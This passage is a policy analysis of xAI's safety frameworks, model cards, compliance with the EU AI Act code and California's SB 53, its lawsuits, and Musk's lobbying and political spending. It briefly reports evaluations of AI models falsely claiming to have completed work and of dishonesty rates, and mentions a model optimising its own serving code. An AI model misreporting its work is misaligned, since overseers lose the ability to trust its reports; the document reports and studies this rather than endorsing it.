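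xAI kept the 50% limit in its December framework. It also wrote there that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark had identified. With that sentence in place, it would be harder to prove that a similar release broke the framework.

### Risk thresholds under the EU chapter

The framework that xAI put into effect on 30 June 2026 uses the terms of the EU code. It covers the four risks that the safety chapter makes mandatory, and xAI promises to proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. That is firmer than much of the December text. The chapter also requires measurable risk tiers, but the public framework mentions tiers without describing any. It also drops both of the earlier numerical limits.

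The model cards don't provide the missing threshold figures. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) calls the model's hazardous biological and chemical knowledge "sub-threshold". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that the model scored below the safety thresholds and that the June framework defines them, but the public framework gives no figures for them.

The missing figures matter because the scores are high. Without its production safeguards, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology troubleshooting. In the Grok Code Fast 1 card, xAI put human experts at 22.1% on that test, though it gave that model only the text questions. Either xAI's threshold is above roughly three times the expert score, or it depends mostly on something other than the test score. There may be a good reason for either, since answering questions about an experiment is easier than doing one, but xAI hasn't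 published its reasoning.

xAI also changed how it uses MASK. It now ignores answers in which the model is obviously playing a role, which deals with the mammoth problem. On this version Grok 4.5 was dishonest 0.67% of the time and Grok 4.6 1.9%, but nobody can compare those results with the earlier 71.9%. xAI described the Grok 4.5 figure as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

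The newer models look better on the old 1-in-20 misuse limit. In xAI's internal tests with safeguards on, Grok 4.6 refused all the dangerous biology and chemistry queries, and Grok 4.5 refused about 97%. Both would meet the limit if the queries were comparable to the ones xAI used in 2025.

The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards also leave out harmful manipulation, one of the four mandatory risks, though xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, has a section on it. xAI writes in its framework that it tests models for loss of control in simulated deployments, but the two later cards mostly report honesty and sycophancy. The Grok 4.5 card did include a useful test of whether the model claims to have done work that it never did. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. xAI didn't repeat that test in the Grok 4.6 card.

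### Outside evaluation, security and incidents

xAI has done some of what the chapter asks on outside evaluation. It gave third-party evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and wrote that they confirmed its own findings on cyber capabilities. It didn't name them or publish their reports. Scale AI, which the card does name, tested whether the model refuses radiological and nuclear requests. Most of the other named partners measured how well Grok does its work, such as writing code or designing parts.

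xAI has removed an evaluator's name from a model card before. According to AI Lab Watch, the first version of the Grok 4 card credited the UK AI Security Institute with testing the model's hacking ability. xAI removed the name within two days but kept the claim that third-party testing had found the model less capable than a human professional. It didn't announce the edit or change the date on the card. The institute may not have wanted the credit, so the removal isn't evidence that the testing never happened. It does show why a published report from a named evaluator is stronger evidence than a sentence in a model card.

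xAI's December framework named several bodies that had helped it decide which steps towards a biological or chemical weapon Grok should not assist with. They included NIST, the US government's standards agency, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group. That was advice on safeguards, which is different from an agreement to let the government test models. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards attribute no result to a government tester.

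xAI's early security claims were stronger than its evidence. In both 2025 frameworks, xAI said its measures could stop a "motivated non-state actor", such as a criminal group, from stealing critical model information. AI Lab Watch called this implausible and suggested that xAI let an auditor comment publicly or release redacted results of simulated attacks. It noted that on the day xAI published the August version, reporters revealed that the company had accidentally exposed hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. A week later, Musk said an engineer had taken xAI's entire code repository. The exposed chats don't prove much about how well xAI guards its models, but the alleged theft is better evidence because an outside thief could recruit or bribe someone with the same access.

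The June 2026 version claims less and gives more detail. xAI no longer makes the claim about non-state actors. It promises to maintain a security goal of withstanding specified attackers, including insiders and state-sponsored groups. It also cites a NIST standard for protecting sensitive information and SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Those evaluations are an external check, but they usually cover a company's general controls, not whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model.

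The framework lists possible sources of incident warnings, including internal tests, staff, users and public posts on X. xAI promises to send incident reports to the authorities within legal deadlines, but it says only that it "may" shut down a system that would make a serious risk materially more likely, and that it "may" review what went wrong afterwards.

None of this proves that xAI has broken the EU chapter, because the AI Office receives documents that the public doesn't. The missing tiers, for example, could be in the unredacted framework. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI has set measurable tiers, tested for manipulation, given evaluators enough access, met its security goal or reported every serious incident. They can't tell for the other signatories either.

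### California's SB 53

xAI published a framework under SB 53 two days before the law took effect, so it met that deadline. Whether it has complied since is less clear. Removing both numerical limits looks like the kind of material change that a developer must publicly explain, yet the June document doesn't explain it. xAI may have given its reasons elsewhere.

The law also requires a transparency report for each new frontier model. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) says developers must post this report before making the model available to others, although the statute also allows posting it at the same time. xAI makes a similar promise on its *Trust & Safety* page, which says the company publishes a detailed card for each frontier model.

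xAI probably missed the deadline for Grok 4.5. Forkast's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5*, a trade press article, reported that the company released the model without a model card or safety benchmarks. The card is dated 14 July 2026, while xAI's EU training summary is dated 8 July. If xAI released the model around the earlier date, the card was about a week late. The delay would be a breach only if xAI hadn't published the required information in another form, because the law doesn't require a model card.

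The evidence conflicts on whether xAI published a model card when it released Grok 4.6. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported a second release in a row without a card, but xAI's card is dated 12 August, the day of the release. The reporter may have missed it, or xAI may have posted it later that day or week. The card's date doesn't settle this, because xAI edited the Grok 4 card without updating its date. xAI has since improved on this, and the Grok 4.6 card includes a changelog of the corrections made on 17 August.

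The summaries of internal-use risks that SB 53 requires are not public. They are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The Grok 4.6 card shows why they matter. Before release, xAI had an early version speed up its own chat service. In five hours the model worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven code changes, three of which xAI now uses. xAI presented this as an achievement, and it may well have been safe, but a model rewriting the software it runs on is the kind of internal use the state would want to know about.

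Wilson Sonsini also notes that SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. xAI's statement that its framework defines the thresholds could therefore have legal consequences if the thresholds did not exist. If they are in a confidential version of the framework, the statement is carelessly worded but not false.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, in an early complaint under the law. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. California's attorney general has acted against xAI over Grok's sexual images, and Arizona's opened an investigation into them too, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. Neither case concerns the catastrophic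 risks that SB 53 covers.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Musk replied on X, "Dario is right."

The reply fits what Musk has said before. In March 2023, the month he founded xAI, he signed an open letter asking developers to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. But the reply doesn't commit xAI to anything. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic promised to take the first of Amodei's steps on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. That step is the best test of Musk's agreement, because xAI could let evaluators in without waiting for its competitors or a treaty.

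xAI made a more definite promise on 29 September, when it signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Since SB 53 requires no outside audit, the accord could add something useful if the auditor can see what it needs and publish what it finds.

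The board committee is likely to be a weaker check at xAI than at most of the other companies, because Musk controls SpaceX and directors would find it hard to delay a release against his wishes. Meta has much the same problem with Mark Zuckerberg. xAI's current framework and the Grok 4.6 card both predate the accord, so neither shows whether the company has appointed an auditor. The auditors who carry out its SOC 2 evaluations don't fill that role, since they check security controls, not model risks.

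### The same tests applied to rivals

Many of xAI's failings are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used vague phrases such as "as appropriate" about important decisions, and some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The scores measure what companies put in writing, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly.

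On that evidence, it would be unfair to single out xAI for writing "may" too often or for not defining acceptable risk. The companies differ more in what they publish and when.

| Item | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety documents for new models | Over a month late for Grok 4, apparently days late for Grok 4.5 | For every model since Claude 2, according to Forkast | Detailed card for GPT-5.6, including harmful behaviour by the model |
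| Plan for detecting and answering misuse, August 2025 | Lacking, according to AI Lab Watch | In place | In place |
| Senior executive in charge of risk, 2025 | None documented | Similar role documented | None documented |
| Evaluators inside the company | Musk agreed with the proposal | Promised | Promised |

Nolan noted that other leading developers had also been criticized for late safety reports, so xAI's delays differ from theirs mainly in degree. AI Lab Watch thought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing much better tests than xAI in 2025, but said they were inconsistent in involving outsiders and explaining results. xAI has narrowed the gap since then. Its 2026 cards report many more safety tests than the Grok Code Fast 1 card did. In one test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful and dual-use hacking requests, compared with 22.8% for Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.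 xAI designed and ran that test, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

The Grok Code Fast 1 release is harder to excuse by comparing xAI with its rivals. OpenAI disputes that it broke its commitments with GPT-5.3-Codex, and an outsider can't easily settle who is right. But xAI's own documents contain both the limit and the result, which exceeds the limit by more than 20 percentage points.

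## Principle or commercial interest

xAI's uneven record on its safety pledges doesn't settle why it supports some rules and fights others, because a company can want a rule and still miss the deadlines in it. Principle, commercial interest, and a simple lack of coordination between Musk and his lawyers could each account for much of what it has done.

### The rival explanations

If xAI acts on principle, it wants governments to prevent catastrophes but not to regulate what models express or learn from. As with the EU chapters, the reasoning is that nobody can undo a catastrophe, whereas a court can compensate a copyright owner and other people can answer a mistaken opinion. A government that supervises a model's answers also gains influence over what millions of people read. A defender could add that a model trained to give approved answers instead of accurate ones is a safety problem. If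 so, concern about safety could lead someone to support SB 1047 and oppose Colorado's law.

The commercial explanation is that xAI supports rules that burden it little and opposes those that burden it more than they burden its rivals. An equal burden on every company may leave a company's competitive position unchanged, and a burden that falls mainly on the market leader can improve it. xAI entered the market late, sells Grok as less restrained than other chatbots, and trains on posts from a social network it owns. Rules about outputs and data could therefore hurt it more than most, while a safety framework places roughly the same burden on every developer and may reassure customers. This explanation could hold even if everyone at xAI is sincere, because people easily come to believe in principles that suit their business.

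Another possibility is that Musk and xAI have no single policy. Musk posts his opinion of a bill without a cost estimate or a legal memo, while the company's lawyers look for claims that might win. By November 2025 xAI's general counsel was James Burnham, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s xAI Taps Former Top DOGE Lawyer as General Counsel* (2025). He had been Musk's lead lawyer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office Musk ran for Trump. If Musk and the lawyers decide separately, they are likely to contradict each other at times.

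| Case | Principle predicts | Commercial interest predicts | Separate decisions predict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Support | Opposition or silence, unless slowing rivals was worth the burden | Musk follows his own views, and xAI may do nothing | Musk endorsed it, with no recorded position from xAI |
| EU safety chapter | Signing | Signing, because the AI Act applies anyway | Whatever the lawyers advise | xAI signed |
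| EU transparency and copyright chapters | Refusing copyright, with transparency less clear | Signing for the same reason, unless the chapters hurt xAI more than rivals | Whatever the lawyers advise | xAI refused both |
| AB 2013 | Opposition | Opposition only if xAI has more to lose than rivals | A lawsuit if the claims look good | xAI sued, while OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without suing |
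| Colorado SB 24-205 | Opposition | Opposition if changing Grok costs more than changing rival models | A lawsuit if the claims look good | xAI sued |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Support | Silence on SB 53, opposition to RAISE's larger penalties | Support from Musk, perhaps nothing from xAI | No recorded position from either |

### Which cases tell them apart

xAI's signing of the EU safety chapter is almost no help in choosing between these explanations. Article 55 already bound xAI, and signing gave it a recognised way to show compliance, so a company motivated by safety, cost or legal caution would have signed.

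Article 53, which underlies the copyright and transparency chapters, also applied whether or not xAI signed, and the Commission said that signing would mean less paperwork. If that was why xAI accepted the safety chapter, it should have accepted all three. For commercial interest to explain the refusal, the other two chapters must have placed some burden on xAI that they did not place on Google or OpenAI, which signed everything. xAI's ownership of X is one possible reason, but the rules on crawling other people's websites have little to do with X's posts, which xAI's group controls. Principle is a better explanation for rejecting the copyright chapter than for rejecting the transparency chapter, which mostly concerns documents for regulators and business customers. A company worried about catastrophic risk might be glad for regulators to have those documents.

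AB 2013 is also hard to explain by commercial interest. A developer that is behind should gain from a rule that makes everyone describe their data, since it learns more from the leaders than they learn from it. OpenAI had at least as much to protect and didn't sue. If xAI wins, its rivals escape the law too, at xAI's expense. The state also wasn't pressing hard. Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* summarises a March 2026 filing in which xAI complained that California had still not properly told the court whether it planned any enforcement. Commercial interest could still explain the suit if xAI expects a much stricter reading of the law later, or if Musk's companies are so used to litigation that another suit adds little expense and does little harm to their reputation.

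xAI's principles and commercial interests are hard to separate in the Colorado case, because xAI says it believes in candour and also uses candour to sell Grok. If a state made Grok more like its competitors, xAI would lose an argument about free speech, and customers would have one less reason to choose Grok.

Musk's silence on SB 53 and RAISE counts against the view that he acts on principle. Both bills concern catastrophic risk and are milder than SB 1047, and he could easily have posted in support. His silence also counts against the view that he simply speaks his mind while xAI's lawyers act separately, because his 2024 views would have led him to speak up again. If xAI cared mainly about cost, it had little reason to comment on SB 53, whose penalties are trivial for it.

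A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on those silences. Suppose that, under the principle explanation, what happened in each of the first five rows of the table had a 70% probability, and what happened in the last had 15%. Under commercial interest, the probabilities are 30% for SB 1047, 70% for the safety chapter, 40% for the other chapters and 50% for each remaining row. The separate-decisions explanation is compatible with almost any outcome, so every row gets one third. Multiplying the probabilities gives 2.5% for principle, 1.1% for interest and 0.1% for separate decisions. But if SB 53 and RAISE count as two silences instead of one, principle falls to 0.4% and interest to 0.5%. Separate decisions has the lowest figure either way, while the order of the other two depends on how the silences are counted.

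Principle as an explanation also deserves less credit than its score suggests, because anyone who proposes it today already knows which cases it has to fit. It does not fit X's support for the Take It Down Act, a federal law on what people may publish. A narrower version, that xAI objects to rules on political expression but not to rules on intimate images, would fit that case but not xAI's later suit against Minnesota's nudification ban.

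### SB 1047 and xAI's present arguments

Musk endorsed a state bill that would have made developers publish their safety protocols and their auditors' reports. xAI now argues in court that state-by-state regulation hampers innovation and that a state can't make it publish facts about its data.

The two positions on state law are easier to reconcile. In August 2024 no state had a safety law for frontier developers, so SB 1047 would have been a single rule, not part of a patchwork. Someone could reasonably support the first such law and still worry about many states passing their own. But Colorado's law was also the first broad state law on high-risk AI, and xAI still objected to it on patchwork grounds.

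Musk's support for SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with xAI's objection to disclosure under AB 2013. SB 1047 let developers redact trade secrets and AB 2013 has no such provision, so Musk could have supported SB 1047 while thinking that AB 2013 takes property. That difference doesn't explain the speech claim, because publishing a redacted document is still compelled speech. xAI could say that a state may compel speech to prevent mass deaths but not to inform shoppers, which would be a respectable position that constitutional law leaves room for. But in its California motion, xAI objected that AB 2013 orders every developer to publish without a case-by-case decision by officials, and SB 1047 would have done the same to every covered developer.

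When Musk endorsed SB 1047, a California bill with many disclosure requirements, on 26 August 2024, X was already fighting compelled disclosure under the state's content-moderation law. X had sued in September 2023, and it won in the Ninth Circuit on 4 September 2024, nine days after Musk's post. Because the two positions overlapped, a gradual change of mind can't explain the conflict. Either Musk saw a difference between disclosures about safety and disclosures about moderation, or he didn't compare his post with X's brief. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and it is the best evidence for treating his views and his lawyers' arguments separately.

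### What a win in California would do to safety laws

xAI's appeal could damage the kind of law that Musk once supported. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, warn that a successful First Amendment claim would become a "roadmap" for challenging every state AI transparency law, and federal ones too. They filed a brief against xAI, but they are right about the speech claim. The effect of a win would depend on which of its arguments the court accepted.

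| Possible ruling | Likely effect on SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny applies to any law that compels factual disclosure | Severe, since every publication duty would need a compelling reason and narrow tailoring |
| AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint because of its exemptions and history | Small, because SB 53 has a different history |
| Intermediate scrutiny applies, and data summaries don't help consumers | Small at first, because SB 53 is meant to protect public safety |
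| AB 2013 takes trade secrets | Small, because SB 53 allows redactions |
| AB 2013 is too vague | Small, because the ruling would turn on terms such as "high-level summary" |
| California wins under intermediate scrutiny | Some, because companies could demand evidence that disclosure works |
| California wins under *Zauderer* | Helpful to the state |

Transformer likewise treats the trade-secret and vagueness claims as a lesser threat to other AI laws than the speech claim.

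SB 53 is more open to legal challenge than AB 2013 in one respect, because a safety framework contains the company's opinions about which risks are serious and how much risk is acceptable, while the size of a dataset is a fact. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California rule that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. Those reports went to the state, not the public, so confidentiality alone might not spare SB 53's summaries of internal use from strict scrutiny. California could answer that judging lawful content differs from judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. It would also have a far better reason for SB 53 than consumer curiosity, and might win even under strict scrutiny.

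Parts of SB 53 would survive almost any free-speech ruling. Its whistleblower protections don't require a company to say anything, and a state can generally punish materially false statements more easily than it can compel true ones.

A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal courts only in the western states. New York and Illinois belong to other circuits, whose judges could follow the reasoning or reject it. RAISE and SB 315 would not be struck down automatically, but they would face new lawsuits in which the companies could cite the ruling as a useful precedent. If the courts of appeals then disagreed, the Supreme Court might well take up the question.

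xAI asked the court for strict scrutiny, whereas a company devoted to safety rules might have limited its suit to trade secrets or asked the court to leave safety disclosures alone. This suggests that protecting safety laws wasn't a high priority for xAI, but it doesn't show that the company wants to destroy SB 53, because lawyers usually ask for the test that most favours their client. Data disclosure and safety also overlap. Whitmer and Rashkovich recall that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind an early image generator because they could look inside it. AB 2013 wouldn't open datasets to inspection, but if a developer named its datasets, people could at least find out whether it had used a contaminated one.

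### What SpaceX told investors

Companies have to warn investors about risks to their business. In SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later amendment to the document it filed before listing its shares, the company cited the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples of AI laws. It wrote that restrictions under such laws could raise costs for xAI and its customers, delay or halt new systems, and force it to change or drop features, "including less constrained modes".

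In its risk section for investors, SpaceX gave SB 53 and RAISE as examples of laws that might burden the business and didn't mention their benefits, although xAI would support both laws if it were acting on principle. But securities lawyers list anything that might hurt a business, whatever the company's policy views, because investors can sue over a risk that was left out. A car maker that sincerely supported crash tests would still have to disclose their cost.

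The phrase about less constrained modes is better evidence. SpaceX gave "Spicy" image generation and an "Unhinged" voice as examples, and acknowledged that such features bring a higher risk of explicit content, misinformation and regulatory scrutiny. A rule on outputs therefore threatens a distinguishing feature of xAI's products, which supports the commercial explanation for the Colorado and Minnesota suits. SpaceX also warned in the filing that adoption of its products could slow if the public lost confidence in AI, which is a commercial reason to support some safety regulation.

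SpaceX told investors that AI made up 93% of a potential market of $28.5 trillion, and that most of it was business applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). The figure describes an ambition, since xAI's actual revenue is a tiny fraction of it. Still, Colorado's law covered some of these business applications, including hiring, lending and insurance.

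### Lobbying

Lobbying records are a poor guide to xAI's policy on AI and to which bills it cared about most. SpaceX's entry in the US Senate register was last updated in January 2026, just before the company bought xAI, and describes its business as "Commercial space launch transportation". Federal reports give one total for all the subjects an organisation lobbied on, so any SpaceX figure would mix AI with rockets, satellites and radio spectrum. It couldn't show what the company spent on, say, the FRONTIER Act.

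SpaceX's newest federal lobbying registration does mention AI. Business Today's *Elon Musk hires Democratic lobbyists as SpaceX braces for Washington scrutiny* reported that the company had hired five lobbyists from Mehlman Consulting, including a former deputy chief of staff to Senator Maria Cantwell, who is due to take over the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2027. Ted Cruz, who has chaired the committee, led the 2025 attempt to freeze state AI laws, so the change of chair will matter for preemption. IRTAFAX's *SpaceX посилила лобістську команду на тлі планів демократів перевірити бізнес Маска* counted seven names on the form, some with Republican backgrounds, and noted that the form lists AI alongside telecommunications and space flight but gives no motive for the hiring. The registration took effect on 1 October, and the first report of fees isn't due until January.

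State records are little better. In the 2025 session of the Texas legislature, 12 lobbyists worked for Tesla, SpaceX and X, for between about $400,000 and nearly $1 million in total, according to The Texas Newsroom's *Want to know who Elon Musk's lobbyists wined and dined?* (2025). Eight worked for SpaceX and four for Tesla, one of whom also represented X. Texas requires lobbyists to report their pay only as a range, and in most cases they don't have to say which politicians they entertained or for which client. The totals therefore can't show how much of the money, if any, went towards lobbying on AI law.

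Even a precise figure for lobbying spending would be weak evidence of which side a company was on. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Anthropic, the bigger spender, has endorsed more regulation than OpenAI has.

### Musk's political spending

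Musk gave about $366 million to federal political committees in the 2025–26 election cycle, more than 60 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in those six months. Freedom Bunker's *Can Elon Musk Rescue Republicans In November?* (2026), relaying The New York Times, reported that $158 million went to the main committee backing Republican Senate candidates and at least $76 million to his own America PAC. The PAC's mailers and advertisements focused on socialism and transgender policy.

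Other donors did spend on AI law. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state AI rules, had raised more than $100 million by late 2025. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale among its donors. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE. Musk isn't among the listed donors, but the list is incomplete, and he also gave to groups that keep their donors private.

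If Musk still wanted frontier safety laws, he could have defended Bores against that campaign with a tiny fraction of what he spent elsewhere, or with a post. If he wanted to stop such laws, he could have joined the campaign publicly. He may have avoided Bores because Bores is a Democrat, but he had backed a Democrat's bill in 2024. The simplest reading is that he wasn't trying to influence AI law with his money.

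Musk had other reasons to want a Republican Congress. House Democrats were calling for investigations into SpaceX's government contracts and his work at DOGE, according to Antena 3's *Musk a cheltuit 366.000.000 de dolari ca să-i ajute pe republicani*. Legis1 puts NASA's awards to SpaceX for lunar landers alone at about $4.04 billion. Musk also gave $2 million to the Republican Attorneys General Association. State attorneys general enforce most of the laws that xAI is fighting, and the ones it has sued are Democrats, so the gift could have helped the company. But it was less than 1% of his total, and attorneys general do much more than enforce AI laws.

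Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, describes OpenAI asking California to toughen a state law it once fought, while its president helps fund a campaign for federal rules that would override the states. Stan attributes this to OpenAI caring more about who writes a rule than about whether a state or Congress makes it. xAI's shifts on state law could have a similar cause, but there is less evidence because xAI has seldom proposed any text of its own.

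### Musk and the Trump administration

Musk's relationship with Trump changed several times while xAI was taking these positions. He endorsed Trump in July 2024, worked in the White House in early 2025, fell out with him by June, and had repaired the relationship by 2026. If loyalty to Trump decided policy at xAI, the company's positions should have changed when the relationship did.

Musk's and xAI's positions on AI legislation mostly didn't follow Musk's relationship with Trump. Musk backed SB 1047, a Democrat's bill, six weeks after endorsing Trump. X was suing over disclosure while Joe Biden was president. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU code of practice during Musk's feud with Trump, but so did most of its rivals, which had no such feud. Even Musk's donations followed the relationship only loosely. Schouten (2025), in *Elon Musk gave $10 million to Republican allies*, reported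 that he made two gifts of $5 million to Republican congressional committees on 27 June 2025, during the feud.

The quarrel was partly about a spending bill that contained the ten-year freeze on state AI laws until the Senate removed the freeze days later. Musk attacked the bill because he thought it would increase the deficit. His opposition doesn't show that he supports state AI regulation, and his donations to the bill's Republican backers don't show that he supports preemption.

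The administration's influence is clearer in what xAI has won. xAI sued California less than three weeks after Trump's order against state AI laws, but AB 2013 was about to take effect, which is enough to explain the timing. Colorado agreed to a pause on the day the Justice Department joined xAI's case. The administration may not be the source of xAI's objections to the Colorado law, but its support made them much more likely to succeed.

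A personal financial link explains that help less well. According to Issue One's *armies of lobbyists helped big tech rack up victories*, Trump's order gave his adviser David Sacks a part in organising the task force that challenges state AI laws. Sacks had already sold his stake in xAI, though he and his firm still held more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. He therefore had reason to favour the industry, but no stake in xAI that would lead him to favour that company in particular.

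Musk has kept his government ties. Formosa Deportiva's *Elon Musk gives $276 million to Republican groups* noted that the defence secretary made him co-director of a Pentagon panel on the future of warfare in September 2026. After the Democrats won Congress in November, he said he was "not MAGA" and felt "pretty foolish" about spending so much. xAI still went ahead with its appeal against California's disclosure law two weeks after the election.
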